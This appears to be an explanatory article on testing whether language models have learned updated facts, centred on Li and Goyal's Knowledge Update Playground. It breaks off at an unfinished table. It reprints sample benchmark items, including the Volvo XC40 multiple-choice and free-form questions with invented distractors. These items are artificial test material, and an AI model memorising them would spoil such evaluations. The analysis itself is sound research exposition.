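# Testing whether a language model has learned an updated fact: multiple-choice and free-form questions

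## What does it mean for a model to have learned an updated fact?

A large language model answers questions about the world largely from what it picked up in training, on documents collected up to some date. When facts change after that date, developers can train the model further on documents that report the changes, but they then need a way to find out whether the further training worked. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the clothing chain H&M, which left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. A model trained on news of the exit might state that H&M left and still recommend H&M to someone who wants to go shopping in Moscow. Whether that model has learned the fact depends on which of at least five meanings of "learned" we use.

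### How a model holds facts, and why they go out of date

A model consists mostly of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word of a document, and after each round the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Facts enter the weights as a by-product. A model trained on many sentences about H&M's shops in Moscow becomes more likely to complete similar sentences correctly, although nobody entered facts about the shops by hand and there is no table where an engineer could look them up.

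Researchers have a partial idea of where a language model stores facts. Much of the evidence, summarised in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), points to the multilayer perceptrons, which are blocks repeated throughout the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wiring of such a block to a switchboard, with weights that connect an incoming pattern representing a subject to the things the model has learned to associate with that subject.

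A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, the model's training data stop in January 2026, the company released it on June 9, 2026, and it will not retire the model before June 9, 2027. In the last guaranteed weeks, the model's information will be about seventeen months old. A model may also give outdated answers about facts that changed shortly before its cutoff because, as Li and Goyal point out, next-word training favours frequent statements over recent ones.

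There are three main ways to change the facts in a finished model. Continued pretraining resumes the next-word training on new documents, such as recent news articles, and the model takes in whatever those documents report. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) applies this method to six models, using only text from after each model's cutoff, and reports that old knowledge survives better than earlier research had suggested. Knowledge editing makes a targeted change to the weights that is meant to replace one fact, such as the usual temperature for baking a cake. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one model write 40,000 such documents, in the form of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained a second model on them together with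 40,000 ordinary web pages.

In document lookup, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds relevant passages and puts them into the prompt, but the model's weights do not change. The weights still hold the old fact, and the model has only that to rely on when the search misses the right passage. *PASTA* (2026), a method for teaching models the contents of news articles, makes the same distinction between supplying knowledge from outside and updating it internally. The question of whether a model has learned a fact really arises only for methods that change the weights.

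### Five senses of "learned"

The five senses of "learned" are easiest to tell apart on a single fact. Each example question below would show something different about a model trained on news of H&M's exit.

| Sense | What the model does | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Its weights hold the new fact in some form | It completes a sentence from one of the news articles |
| Recognised | It picks out the new fact when it sees it | "Which is true: H&M has left Russia, has moved its head office there, or has doubled its shops there?" |
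| Recalled | It produces the new fact with no options in view | "What happened to H&M's business in Russia?" |
| Preferred | It gives the new fact rather than the old one | "Does H&M run shops in Russia, or has it left?" |
| Used | It applies the new fact where nobody mentions it | "Where can I buy inexpensive clothes in Moscow?" |

Storage is memorisation. Recognition and recall are the two forms of retrieval, which means bringing out stored information when a question requires it. Preference also involves retrieval, but it concerns which of two stored answers the model brings out. Use goes beyond memorisation and retrieval because the model must retrieve the fact without a cue and then reason with it.

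Storage is the hardest of the five to observe, because nobody can simply read a fact off the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, propose a definition that relies on behaviour alone. They put each question *q* to a model eight times, have a second model grade the answers, and compute the share that is correct among those the grader could mark as right or wrong:

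*g*(*q*) = correct / (correct + incorrect).

A model "encodes", or stores, a fact if *g*(*q*) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that recreate the setting in which the fact probably appeared in training. In the first task, the model continues a Wikipedia passage that ends just before the answer. In the second, it answers a direct question placed after the same passage. A model "knows" a fact if *g*(*q*) exceeds 0.5 on each of four questions that vary in wording and direction. For instance, the model should be able to answer both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

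The definition of storage requires at least one success, because a single success in a favourable setting is good evidence that the model has stored the fact. The definition of knowledge requires success every time, because knowledge should survive a change of wording. Failure is harder to interpret. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may miss some facts that a model encodes, so a low score does not prove that the facts are absent.

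A model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Memorizing is Not Enough*, found that a model trained repeatedly on the same sentence could complete that sentence about 95% of the time but could answer rephrased questions about it only about 20% of the time. Papers define "memorisation" differently. Xu and colleagues reserve it for completing a training sentence verbatim. Li and Goyal use it for everything that direct questions can test, including recognition and recall, and contrast it with "reasoning", which corresponds to using the fact. Two papers that both report high memorisation may therefore have measured different things.

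A multiple-choice question tests recognition. The model only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than the other options, and a vague association may be enough. A free-form question tests recall, which means the model has to produce the answer without seeing it listed.

An answer can state a fact without applying it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invent a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it cools below −10 °C, and one of their questions is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The right answer is no, because the cold would melt it. A reply that only repeats that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C doesn't answer the question, so the researchers count it as correct under lenient grading and wrong under strict grading. They treat a large gap between the two scores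 as a sign that a model can state a fact but not work with it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, call a similar shortfall the "Knowing–Using Gap". They measure it with questions that chain two facts together, such as one that requires the model to work out which country a city is in before it can name that country's capital.

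### Why an update differs from an addition

These distinctions apply to any new fact, except for preference, which requires an old answer for the new one to compete with. Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of new knowledge. Novel knowledge concerns something the model has never encountered, such as a newly proposed theory. Incremental knowledge adds to what the model has learned about a familiar subject, such as a new publication by an established author. Updated knowledge replaces something the model learned earlier, as when a sports team appoints a new coach. A model that fails to learn either of the first two kinds will probably guess or say that it does not know, but one that fails to learn an update may give the old answer with complete confidence.

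An updated fact may be no harder to store than a new one. In the repetition experiment of Xu and colleagues, completion scores levelled off at about 95% for novel, incremental and updated facts. This is one experiment on one fairly small model, but it suggests that the old and new facts begin to compete after storage, when the model is asked a question and could give either answer.

Li and Goyal hypothesise that the outcome of that competition depends on which training texts a prompt resembles. Suppose a model was trained on encyclopedia articles that describe H&M's withdrawal from Russia and on advertisements that list its shops in Moscow malls. It can memorise both without resolving the contradiction. A prompt that resembles an encyclopedia article will then tend to bring out the withdrawal, and one that resembles an advertisement will tend to bring out the shops. If so, a model can have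 the new fact in its weights and still produce the old one whenever the wording of a question is closer to its original training data. The hypothesis would also explain the case of the Moscow shopper, whose question sounds much more like an advertisement than a news report.

An updated fact competes with an old one, so a test can measure how often the old fact comes back, which isn't possible for a newly added fact. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) reports separate scores for acquiring facts and overwriting them. For overwriting, it samples several answers to each simple question and counts the item as a failure if the old fact appears in any of them. This rule is strict, and whether it is fair depends on what the training was supposed to achieve.

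### Overwriting the old fact or keeping it as history

Knowledge editing usually aims to replace the old fact with the new one. In *LOKA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues make the removal explicit, describing a knowledge update as unlearning unwanted information and learning new information at the same time. Replacement is the natural goal when the old statement was an error, since there is no reason to keep a statement that was never true.

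A fact that has merely expired is a different case. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that editing research had treated the two cases the same way, and they demonstrate the problem with a model that named Donald Trump as the current US president and Barack Obama as the former one. After they used an editing method to make Joe Biden the current president, the model named Biden. But it still gave Obama as the former president and dated the current term from 2017, so Trump's presidency was missing from its history.

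Yin and colleagues found the same thing at scale with AToKe, a benchmark built from thousands of facts that change over time, which they used to ask edited models about the present and earlier periods. After a single edit with ROME, a leading method, the model correctly answered 99.99% of the questions that gave a date and asked about the new fact, but only 2.41% of those about the old fact, which had been its answer before the edit.

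Under the update view, which Li and Goyal adopt, the model should retain both facts, giving the new one by default when a question concerns the present and the old one when it concerns the earlier period. Recent work indicates that a model can do this if its training covers the past as well as the present. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) combines continued pretraining, on material that includes questions about the old facts, with further training on pairs of better and worse answers. On AToKe's dated questions about the old fact, the second step raised accuracy from 78.2% to 95.4%, while direct edits to the weights reached 30.3% at most. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) further trained a model on real facts that had changed between 2001 and 2023, such as who coached a given football club. When the training material did not rehearse a fact, the model got wrong about a quarter of the past-year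 questions that it had answered correctly before.

The goal also determines what counts as a mistake. If the aim is to overwrite the old fact, any appearance of it is a failure. If the aim is to keep it as history, it is wrong only as an answer about the present, so a test question has to make clear which period it concerns. For example, "H&M used to have shops in Moscow, but it has left Russia" is a good answer, but a rule that penalises every mention of the old fact would mark it as a failure.

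### Three kinds of test

Researchers mainly use three kinds of question to test whether a model has learned an updated fact. A new-versus-distractors test is a multiple-choice question whose options are the new fact and invented wrong answers (distractors), but not the old fact. A new-versus-old test is also multiple choice, but includes the old fact as an option. A free-form question gives no options, and the model has to describe some detail of the event in its own words, such as what caused the change or when it happened.

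Of the five senses, the first kind of question is meant to test recognition, the second preference and the third recall. Li and Goyal gave all three kinds to the same models in their Knowledge Update Playground, a benchmark built on fictitious news about 1,000 people, companies, landmarks and other entities, so the tests can be compared on the same set of updates. None of the three covers the case of the Moscow shopper, so they wrote a separate set of 60 questions by hand. Each leaves the entity unnamed but is likely to bring it into the answer.

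## How is one update turned into test questions?

Li and Goyal built the training articles and the tests in their Knowledge Update Playground from the same material. For each entity, they had an old fact, a new fact and an invented account of how the new fact replaced the old one. The news articles for training are based on the account, the multiple-choice options come from the two facts, and the free-form questions come from details in the articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the writing. The models to be updated were two smaller open ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

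### Finding facts that can change

The benchmark's 1,000 entities fall into ten categories, including people, companies, laws and sports. GPT-4o proposed candidates, starting from a short list that Li and Goyal picked by hand. An entity had to be open to change, which ruled out historic events, and well known enough for the test models to hold facts about it. To check the second condition, Li and Goyal had the test models write a Wikipedia-style article about each candidate and compared it with the real one. They kept an entity if the two texts scored above 0.1 on ROUGE-2, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many two-word sequences they share.

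GPT-4o then listed current facts about each entity and filtered them. It removed facts that can no longer change, such as Geoffrey Hinton's invention of Boltzmann machines, and facts that could change in principle but not plausibly, such as the location of the White House. It also removed opinions, such as "NVIDIA is a visionary AI company." Five candidate facts per entity went on to the next step.

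For each old fact, GPT-4o had to propose something that could happen within two years and would make the fact false. Li and Goyal's instructions rule out simply naming a new manager of the New York Yankees, because that only replaces one word with another. They also rule out changes that leave the old fact true. For example, if the old fact is that Emma Watson works on sustainable fashion, a new interest in biodiversity doesn't count, because she could do both. Retirements and closures are allowed only as a last resort. GPT-4o wrote more realistic updates when it also had to invent the events leading from the old fact to the new one, and those events later guided the articles.

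For the final filter, Li and Goyal presented each old fact and each new fact to the models as a True/False question and kept a pair only if the models answered "True" for the old fact and "False" for the new one. About 30% of the pairs failed. From the rest they kept one pair per entity, because two invented futures for the same entity often contradicted each other.

Without this filter, later scores would be hard to interpret. A model that never held the old fact has nothing to update, and one that already accepts the new fact can pass the test without any training. However, a True/False question tests only recognition, and rejecting the new fact, the second half of the check, is fairly easy. A model that tends to answer "False" to any surprising claim will do so even if it knows nothing that contradicts the new fact.

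### Writing the evidence documents

GPT-4o wrote five news articles for each update. It first wrote five guides, each for a different audience, with names, places, figures, and dates between 2025 and 2027. These details had to differ between guides without contradicting one another. GPT-4o then drafted the articles and revised each one to imitate the style of a real article. A free-form question can therefore depend on a detail that the model saw in only one of the five articles.

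The evidence documents contain 3.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Li and Goyal mixed them with real news about the same entities, an average of 47.6 articles per entity and 52.4 million tokens in all. The invented events make up about 6% of the training text, and each appears among many other items about its entity, as it would in a real news archive.

Li and Goyal keep the one-sentence statements of the old and new facts out of the training text and use them to build the tests. Many earlier benchmarks train a model on the bare statement of the new fact. Li and Goyal consider this too artificial to show how well a model learns from actual documents.

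### The Volvo XC40 Recharge as three tests

One of the updates concerns the Volvo XC40 Recharge, an electric car. The old fact is that the car's software and infotainment system get wireless (over-the-air) updates. The new fact is that both now run on Volvo's own operating system. The two free-form questions below use Li and Goyal's wording. The options restate their two facts, and the distractors are made-up examples that follow their rules.

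The new-versus-distractors item sets the new fact (B) among three inventions:

*Which of the following about the Volvo XC40 Recharge is true?*

- A. The XC40 Recharge uses a 300-kilowatt rear motor from a new supplier in Gothenburg, Sweden.
- B. The XC40 Recharge uses a proprietary Volvo OS for its software and infotainment.
- C. The XC40 Recharge uses battery cells from a factory near Valencia, Spain, that employs 2,400 people.
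- D. The XC40 Recharge uses seat fabric that Volvo makes from old fishing nets in Bergen, Norway.

In the new-versus-old item, the old fact (C) replaces one of the distractors, and B is still the right answer:

*Which of the following about the Volvo XC40 Recharge is true?*

- A. The XC40 Recharge uses a 300-kilowatt rear motor from a new supplier in Gothenburg, Sweden.
- B. The XC40 Recharge uses a proprietary Volvo OS for its software and infotainment.
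- C. The XC40 Recharge uses over-the-air updates for its software and infotainment.
- D. The XC40 Recharge uses seat fabric that Volvo makes from old fishing nets in Bergen, Norway.

Of the two free-form questions, the first asks for a detail of the event and the second for its cause:

- "When did Volvo begin using its proprietary Volvo OS for vehicle software platforms?"
- "Why does Volvo prefer USB drive updates over over-the-air updates?"

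A single prompt generates the multiple-choice options. It supplies the entity, the new fact and the entity's Wikipedia page, and it sets these rules:

- Each distractor is false but specific, and refers to a particular aspect of the Wikipedia page.
- Each distractor is longer than the right option and has more details, such as numbers, names and places.
- No distractor gives a specific date.
- All four options share the same tense and sentence structure, and call the entity by its name.
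- The right option follows directly from the new fact and contains no modifiers such as "strictly" or "entirely".

The length rule works against a common weakness of multiple-choice tests, where the right answer is often the longest and most careful option. But it may introduce the opposite weakness, because a test that always follows the rule makes the right option the shortest of the four. The ban on dates probably has a similar purpose, since a date after the model's cutoff would mark an option as recent news.

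For the free-form questions, GPT-4o received an article and had to write 20 to 30 questions with answers that the article supports. Each question had to make sense to someone who had seen neither the article nor the other questions. The finished free-form test has 4,200 questions, about four per update. Of these, 1,100 are about causes and consequences and 3,100 are about details of the event. Each multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions, one per entity.

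The new fact does not mention USB drives, so a model could learn that the car has a Volvo operating system and still be unable to answer the USB question. Because Li and Goyal state the new fact in the prompt for every free-form question, these questions test only what else the model learned from the articles.

The example also has a flaw, because a car can run on its maker's own operating system and still get over-the-air updates. In June 2021, Volvo Cars announced such a system on its *Press & Media* pages for the next generation of electric Volvos, along with more frequent over-the-air updates. The contradiction in the Playground's version comes from the USB drives, which the one-sentence new fact leaves out. B and C could therefore both be true in the new-versus-old item, so a model that picks C has not clearly made a mistake.

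### Swapping a name and rewriting a situation

Li and Goyal divide updates into two types. An entity substitution changes one element of a statement, as when a person who lived in Boston now lives in New York. A contextual rewrite changes the whole statement, often affecting other facts. In one of their examples, the software company Intuit moves the functions of its budgeting app, Mint, into its accounting product, QuickBooks, and shuts Mint down. Substitutions make up 10.2% of the updates in the Playground and rewrites 89.8%. The four earlier datasets they compared with theirs contain only substitutions.

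The type of update limits the questions a researcher can ask. When an update substitutes one fact for another, the same short question fits both facts. For example, the answer to "Where does she live?" changes from Boston to New York. Other cities make natural distractors, and a simple program can check the response. But there is little else to ask, because the update doesn't include why she moved or what happened next.

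The old and new facts in a rewrite seldom both answer a question like "Which operating system does the XC40 Recharge use?" The new fact answers it, but the old fact is about how software updates arrive. The multiple-choice options therefore have to be whole statements. Free-form questions can ask about the event itself, including its cause, timing and effects. Because the answers will vary in wording, Li and Goyal have an LLM judge, a second language model, compare them with the articles.

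Such questions also need articles that contain the answers. Li and Goyal read 50 randomly chosen updates from each of three datasets. In the Playground, 40% of the updates had a cause outside the entity, such as a change in a country's foreign policy, and 42% came with effects on the wider world. The figures were 6% and 2% in GrowOver, an earlier benchmark for continued pretraining, and 4% and 2% in ConflictBank, which tests how models handle contradictory information. The percentages are rough because the samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

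### Invented updates and real ones

Researchers invent updates mainly because no model can have learned them in advance. Real updates lose this advantage once developers train newer models on more recent text, and researchers who use them have several ways to deal with this.

To build *WikiFactDiff*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) compared two snapshots of Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. They labelled each fact new, obsolete or static and discarded cases where the nature of the change was unclear. They chose the first date so that the new facts would not overlap with the Pile, a text collection used to train many open models. Of the 327,688 updates they collected, only 32,875 replace one fact with another. Most of the others add a new entity or a new kind of information about an existing one, so a preference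 between old and new can be tested on only about a tenth of the collection. To test a replacement, they give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "India's head of state is", without showing it either answer. The model succeeds if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

*Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) builds its EvolvingQA benchmark from monthly Wikipedia snapshots. GPT-3.5 is given the earlier and later versions of an edited passage and decides whether any fact has changed. If so, it writes one question with an outdated answer and an updated one. The example in the prompt is Alaska's rank among the world's largest countries if it were independent, which goes from 16th to 17th. Some edits correct an error rather than record a change in the world, and this was probably one of them, since Alaska's area is unlikely to have changed between February and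 March 2023.

*EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts into stable, evolved and uncharted ones by comparing snapshots of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. Its builders can change these dates to suit newer models. Without any documents, Llama and Mistral models gave the current answer to only about 7% and 6% of the simple questions about evolved facts, compared with about 30% for stable ones.

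*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) uses both real and invented material. Its new facts come from Associated Press articles from September 2024 and from made-up people with random names, such as Falekefud Rabajevu. Its updates are 125 real changes to medical guidelines, such as a lower minimum age for a narcolepsy drug, and invented new names for functions in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. The programming set keeps only questions that the model answered correctly with the old name, which shows that the model knows the old fact. The medical set keeps only questions to which the model did not already give the new answer, which shows that it lacks the new fact. Some of the medical "updates" may therefore be additions, because the model may never have learned the earlier guideline. The Playground's True/False filter checks both that the model knows the old fact and that it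 lacks the new one.

New snapshots keep the real updates recent, but each version contains different questions, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. With a fixed set, newer models may already have trained on the updates. The September 2024 news articles were unknown to the models that Wu and colleagues tested, but they fall well within the training period of Claude Fable 5. Invented updates remain usable for longer, though not indefinitely. Li and Goyal have released their dataset, and if a developer's web collection includes it, later models will have trained on the invented articles too.

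Invented updates can also be implausible. Ammar Khodja and colleagues give the example of changing Albert Einstein's field from physics to biology, which leaves unclear whether *E* = *mc*² would then be a result in biology. Li and Goyal found that more than 40% of the time-related facts in ConflictBank were logically impossible, such as awards to people who had already died. Their own rules exclude such cases, but some of their updates are still far-fetched. In one, the annual UN climate conferences become purely ceremonial. Another involves a real actress in an invented scandal, which is a reason to be cautious about publishing such material.

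An update's implausibility may matter less than expected. Ammar Khodja and colleagues applied several knowledge-editing methods to their real replacements and got results broadly similar to those on CounterFact, a benchmark whose updates are random. They concluded that the methods work equally well whether or not an update is realistic. However, they edited single facts in one model, GPT-J, and tested it with fill-in-the-blank sentences. Continued pretraining on news articles might give different results, since a far-fetched story could conflict with much more of what the model has learned.

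The problem with a realistic update, by contrast, is that it may come true. Part of the Mint example came true before Li and Goyal published their paper in July 2025. On 31 October 2023, Credit Karma (2023), a personal finance company that Intuit owns, announced that Mint was going away and would become part of its own service. According to Engadget's *Intuit is shutting down Mint, its popular free budget-tracking app* (2023), Intuit first planned to close the app on 1 January 2024 and then moved the date to 24 March. Li and Goyal's new fact is right that Mint would close but wrong that its functions would move to QuickBooks, since they went to Credit Karma.

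A half-true update can distort the tests in two ways. A model that learned of Mint's real closure from ordinary news might choose the new fact because it partly matches that news, even if the model learned nothing from the invented articles. The real news that Li and Goyal added as background may also include reports about Credit Karma, and the training text would then contain two conflicting accounts of what happened to the app.

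By contrast, the old fact about the Volvo is still true. Volvo Cars (2024) renamed the XC40 Recharge the EX40 in February 2024, so the entity's name was out of date before the paper appeared. In March 2026, Volvo Cars (2026) began its largest over-the-air update so far, for around 2.5 million cars, and Move Electric's *This huge Volvo update will affect 2.5 MILLION cars worldwide* (2026) lists the EX40 among them. A model trained on recent news will therefore have more evidence for the old fact than Llama or Mistral had.

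Repeating the True/False check on each new model would solve part of the problem. A model that has learned that Mint closed should reject the old fact, and the pair would drop out. But a model whose training data stop at the end of 2023, when Mint was still running, could correctly accept the old fact. It could also reject the new one because it had learned that Mint was moving to Credit Karma. The pair would then pass the check, although the model had already learned half of the update.

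## What happens when the same models take all the tests?

Li and Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the Playground's articles with three methods and gave the resulting models all of their tests. A single model's scores can differ widely between tests. Mistral, trained with the method they propose, picked the new fact in 71.0% of the new-versus-distractors questions and 34.5% of the new-versus-old questions. On the 60 indirect questions, which don't name the entity, only 1.8% of its answers reflected the new fact.

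### Three ways of training on the articles

In plain continued pretraining, Li and Goyal trained the models once on the whole collection, both invented articles and real news. As with the other two methods, they mixed in 1% general text, a common precaution against a model losing what it learned earlier.

The second method adds rephrased articles. GPT-4o rewrote each invented article in other styles, such as Reddit posts and podcast transcripts, so that each update appeared in more wordings.

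Memory conditioned training is Li and Goyal's own method. It builds on their hypothesis that a prompt brings out whichever fact the model learned from similar text, and it places older material about the entity directly in front of the news, so that text of the older kind also leads to the new fact. Most developers do not publish their pretraining documents, so the model's own output stands in for them:

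1. Before training, the model writes a Wikipedia-style article about each entity from what its weights hold.
2. A program cuts this article into chunks, which Li and Goyal call "memory".
3. During training, a randomly chosen chunk goes in front of each document about that entity.
4. The model reads the chunk, but only its predictions of the document count when the training procedure adjusts the weights.

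If the chunk *m* takes up the first |*m*| of *N* tokens, the quantity that training reduces is

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁), summed over *n* from |*m*| + 1 to *N*.

For H&M, a chunk might describe the company's shops in Moscow, and the article after it would report the exit from Russia. The model then learns to predict the exit just after reading about the shops. If the sum also covered the chunk, the model would be trained to predict both the old fact and the new one in the same text.

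The test follows the same order. The model first writes what it remembers about the question, then answers with that text in its context. This is effectively a chain of thought, so Li and Goyal let the other models write one too and measured every method with and without one.

They left out knowledge editing because editing methods are designed to replace a single element, while most of the updates they tested rewrite a whole situation. To compare against document lookup, they split the training collection into 256-token passages, searched it with the question and its four options, and put the five best matches in the prompt. They treat the result as an upper bound because the options share wording with the articles, which makes the search easy.

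### Scores on the two multiple-choice tests

The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 questions in each test on which the model picked the new fact. The figures in brackets in the last two columns are the percentages for the old fact. Every prompt included four worked examples.

| Training | Chain of thought | Llama, new versus distractors | Mistral, new versus distractors | Llama, new versus old | Mistral, new versus old |
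|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 14.2 | 16.1 | 1.0 (93.0) | 2.9 (90.7) |
| None | Yes | 21.9 | 26.4 | 3.3 (87.6) | 2.7 (91.8) |
| Plain | No | 20.0 | 17.4 | 5.7 (83.6) | 4.3 (84.3) |
| Plain | Yes | 41.5 | 34.5 | 17.3 (67.2) | 4.2 (88.3) |
| Rephrased articles | No | 25.7 | 37.8 | 8.5 (80.0) | 28.8 (50.8) |
| Rephrased articles | Yes | 41.1 | 58.9 | 19.7 (66.1) | 40.4 (41.4) |
| Memory conditioned | No | 30.1 | 28.4 | 7.6 (83.9) | 8.7 (79.3) |
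| Memory conditioned | Yes | 60.7 | 71.0 | 45.1 (45.4) | 34.5 (57.8) |
| Document lookup | – | 93.0 | 93.0 | 82.2 (15.9) | 74.5 (20.8) |

Random guessing would give 25%. The untrained models mostly score below that on the new-versus-distractors test because the distractors often look more plausible to them than the new fact.

Without a chain of thought, plain continued pretraining appears to have very little effect, with Llama gaining 5.8 percentage points on the new-versus-distractors test and Mistral gaining 1.3. When the same trained models write out a chain of thought before answering, their scores rise to 41.5% and 34.5%. A developer who tested them only without a chain of thought would probably conclude that they had learned almost nothing from the articles.

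In the new-versus-old results, Llama with memory conditioned training and a chain of thought picked the new fact 45.1% of the time and the old fact 45.4% of the time. The remaining 9.5% covers the two distractors and any response without a usable choice. Random guessing would produce shares of 25%, 25% and 50%. Llama therefore rejects the distractors fairly reliably and divides its answers almost equally between the two facts. These totals don't show whether it switches between the two facts on every entity or consistently picks the new fact for half of them and the old fact for the rest.

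The three shares also show where a gain comes from. Untrained Llama, with a chain of thought, has shares of 3.3% (new), 87.6% (old) and 9.1% (other). Memory conditioned training barely changes the last share, so nearly all of the new fact's gain comes from the old fact's share. When Mistral trains on rephrased articles, the old fact's share falls by about 50 points, from 91.8% to 41.4%, but the new fact's share rises by only about 38. The rest goes to distractors or unusable answers, whose share more than triples, from 5.5% to 18.2%. A model can thus choose the old fact less often without learning the new one well enough to pick it out.

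The choice of test affects which training method looks best and how much a method appears to help. On the new-versus-distractors test, memory conditioned training with a chain of thought leads for both models. On the new-versus-old test, it still leads for Llama, but Mistral scores 5.9 points higher with rephrased articles. Plain training raises Mistral's score from 26.4% to 34.5% on the new-versus-distractors test, but only from 2.7% to 4.2% on the new-versus-old test.

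Document lookup does much better than any training method, scoring 93.0% for both models on the first test. But adding the old fact to the options still lowers Llama's score by about 11 points and Mistral's by about 18, although the prompt contains passages from the training collection.

Li and Goyal state in their abstract that memory conditioned training improves results on direct questions "by up to 25.4%". This is a difference in percentage points. Llama scored 45.1% with their method and 19.7% with rephrased articles, so its score more than doubled. This is the most favourable of four comparisons with the best rival method. Memory conditioned training also led by 19.2 and 12.1 points on the new-versus-distractors test, but trailed by 5.9 points on direct questions with Mistral. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a lead of 53.6%, which compares Mistral with a chain of thought under their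 method (71.0%) with Mistral without one under plain training (17.4%). When both write a chain of thought, the lead is 36.5 points.

Li and Goyal also checked whether training made the models lose existing knowledge. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, plain training lowered Llama's score from 65.0% to 64.7% and Mistral's from 62.3% to 60.7%. They then asked the trained models a True/False question about each old fact, with the date given in the prompt as December 2023. The models answered "True" at least 97.1% of the time under all three methods. This is a good result under the update view, which aims for models to keep the old fact. But the same models often favour the old fact when the prompt has no date. To show that they can tell the two periods apart, one would also need to give a date after the update and see whether the answers switch to "False".

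### Why does writing first help?

Most of the advantage of memory conditioned training depends on the chain of thought, which raises Llama's score on the new-versus-old test from 7.6% to 45.1%. Without it, Llama scores about the same as it does with rephrased articles (30.1% against 25.7% on the new-versus-distractors test, and 7.6% against 8.5% on the new-versus-old test), and Mistral scores much worse.

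This surprised Li and Goyal, because earlier research had found that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, whereas their questions test knowledge. They propose that the weights hold both the old fact and the new one, and the model cannot resolve the conflict internally. Writing down what it remembers puts the new fact in its context, and language models reason better about text in their context than about what their weights hold. On this account, their own method gains most because its training documents have the same order as the test, with a recollection first and the new fact after it.

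Some of the scores support this explanation. Document lookup, which also puts the new fact in front of the model, produces the highest scores in the table. Other scores suggest that the explanation is incomplete. A chain of thought raises the untrained models by 7.7 and 10.3 points on the new-versus-distractors test, although they have no invented news to remember. Part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps from comparing the options more carefully. Writing first can also help only if the model writes down the new fact, and it does not help Mistral on the new-versus-old test after plain training. Mistral's score stays at about 4%, and it picks the old fact slightly more often than when it answers directly (88.3% against 84.3%).

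Li and Goyal read 100 chains of thought from multiple-choice questions that Llama and Mistral had answered correctly. In 25% of them, the model only copied or reworded the options. The others contained an average of 1.68 concrete details beyond the options. Li and Goyal could trace 58% of those details to the invented articles, and the models made up the rest. In one example, the model correctly recalls that the rugby coach Jamie Joseph received an indefinite suspension for unauthorised communications with his players during a match, but it gets the opponent and the year wrong.

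Only 35% of the examples contained no invented details. It is unclear whether that figure includes the chains that merely copied the options, but either way, most of the real recollections mixed true details with false ones. Multiple-choice scoring gives these answers full credit because only the final letter counts. The check would be more informative if it also covered wrong answers. If those contained just as many details from the articles, it would be hard to argue that remembering the details led the models to the right option.

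### Scores on the free-form questions

For the free-form test, Li and Goyal compared only two methods, both with a chain of thought. They included rephrased articles because that was the strongest competing method in the multiple-choice tests. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, was the LLM judge, and the table gives the percentage of answers it accepted.

| Training | Llama, causes and consequences | Mistral, causes and consequences | Llama, event details | Mistral, event details |
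|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased articles | 56.8 | 61.1 | 34.9 | 47.0 |
| Memory conditioned | 65.9 | 68.6 | 52.5 | 64.3 |

Both models score higher on questions about why an update happened, or what followed from it, than on questions about event details such as names, dates and numbers. With rephrased articles, Llama's scores on the two kinds of question differ by almost 22 points. Memory conditioned training helps more with event details, where both models are weaker. It adds about 17 points there for each model, but only 7 to 9 points on causes and consequences.

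These scores aren't directly comparable with the multiple-choice results. The free-form test is harder because the model can't guess a person's name from four options. But it is also easier because the prompt for each question contains the new fact, so the model never has to choose between the new fact and the old one. The ranking of methods for Mistral changes accordingly. Rephrased articles gave the better score when the old fact was an option, but memory conditioned training is ahead by 17.3 points on event details in the free-form test.

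Li and Goyal do not give a free-form score for the untrained models, which matters more for questions about causes than for questions about details. A model that reads in its prompt that a festival has given up private sponsors could make a sensible guess about the reason, and a lenient judge might accept it, but the model could hardly guess the date. Some of the gap between the two kinds of question may therefore reflect guessing.

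There is some evidence that the format makes a similar difference for other kinds of model. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) tests updates in models that handle images as well as text. When these models answer in their own words, what they already know about a subject helps them learn an updated fact. In multiple choice, the earlier knowledge "often acts as a strong distractor", and the models do worse on updated facts than on entirely new ones.

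### Scores on the indirect questions

Li and Goyal wrote the 60 indirect questions by hand because GPT-4o could not produce them reliably. The answer to each question is a list. In one update, for example, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gives up all of its private sponsorships, and the question is "What events does Baillie Gifford still sponsor?" A model that applies the new fact should leave the festival out, but in the failure that Li and Goyal show, the model lists it first.

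The researchers made the test favourable to the models in two ways. They chose only entities whose multiple-choice questions both Llama and Mistral had answered correctly, so a failure is unlikely to mean that the models had never learned the update. They also trained the models further on the 4,200 free-form questions and their answers, which gave the models more practice with the same events. They then sorted the models' answers by whether they implied the new fact, the old fact or neither.

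| Model | Training or help | New fact (%) | Old fact (%) | Neither (%) |
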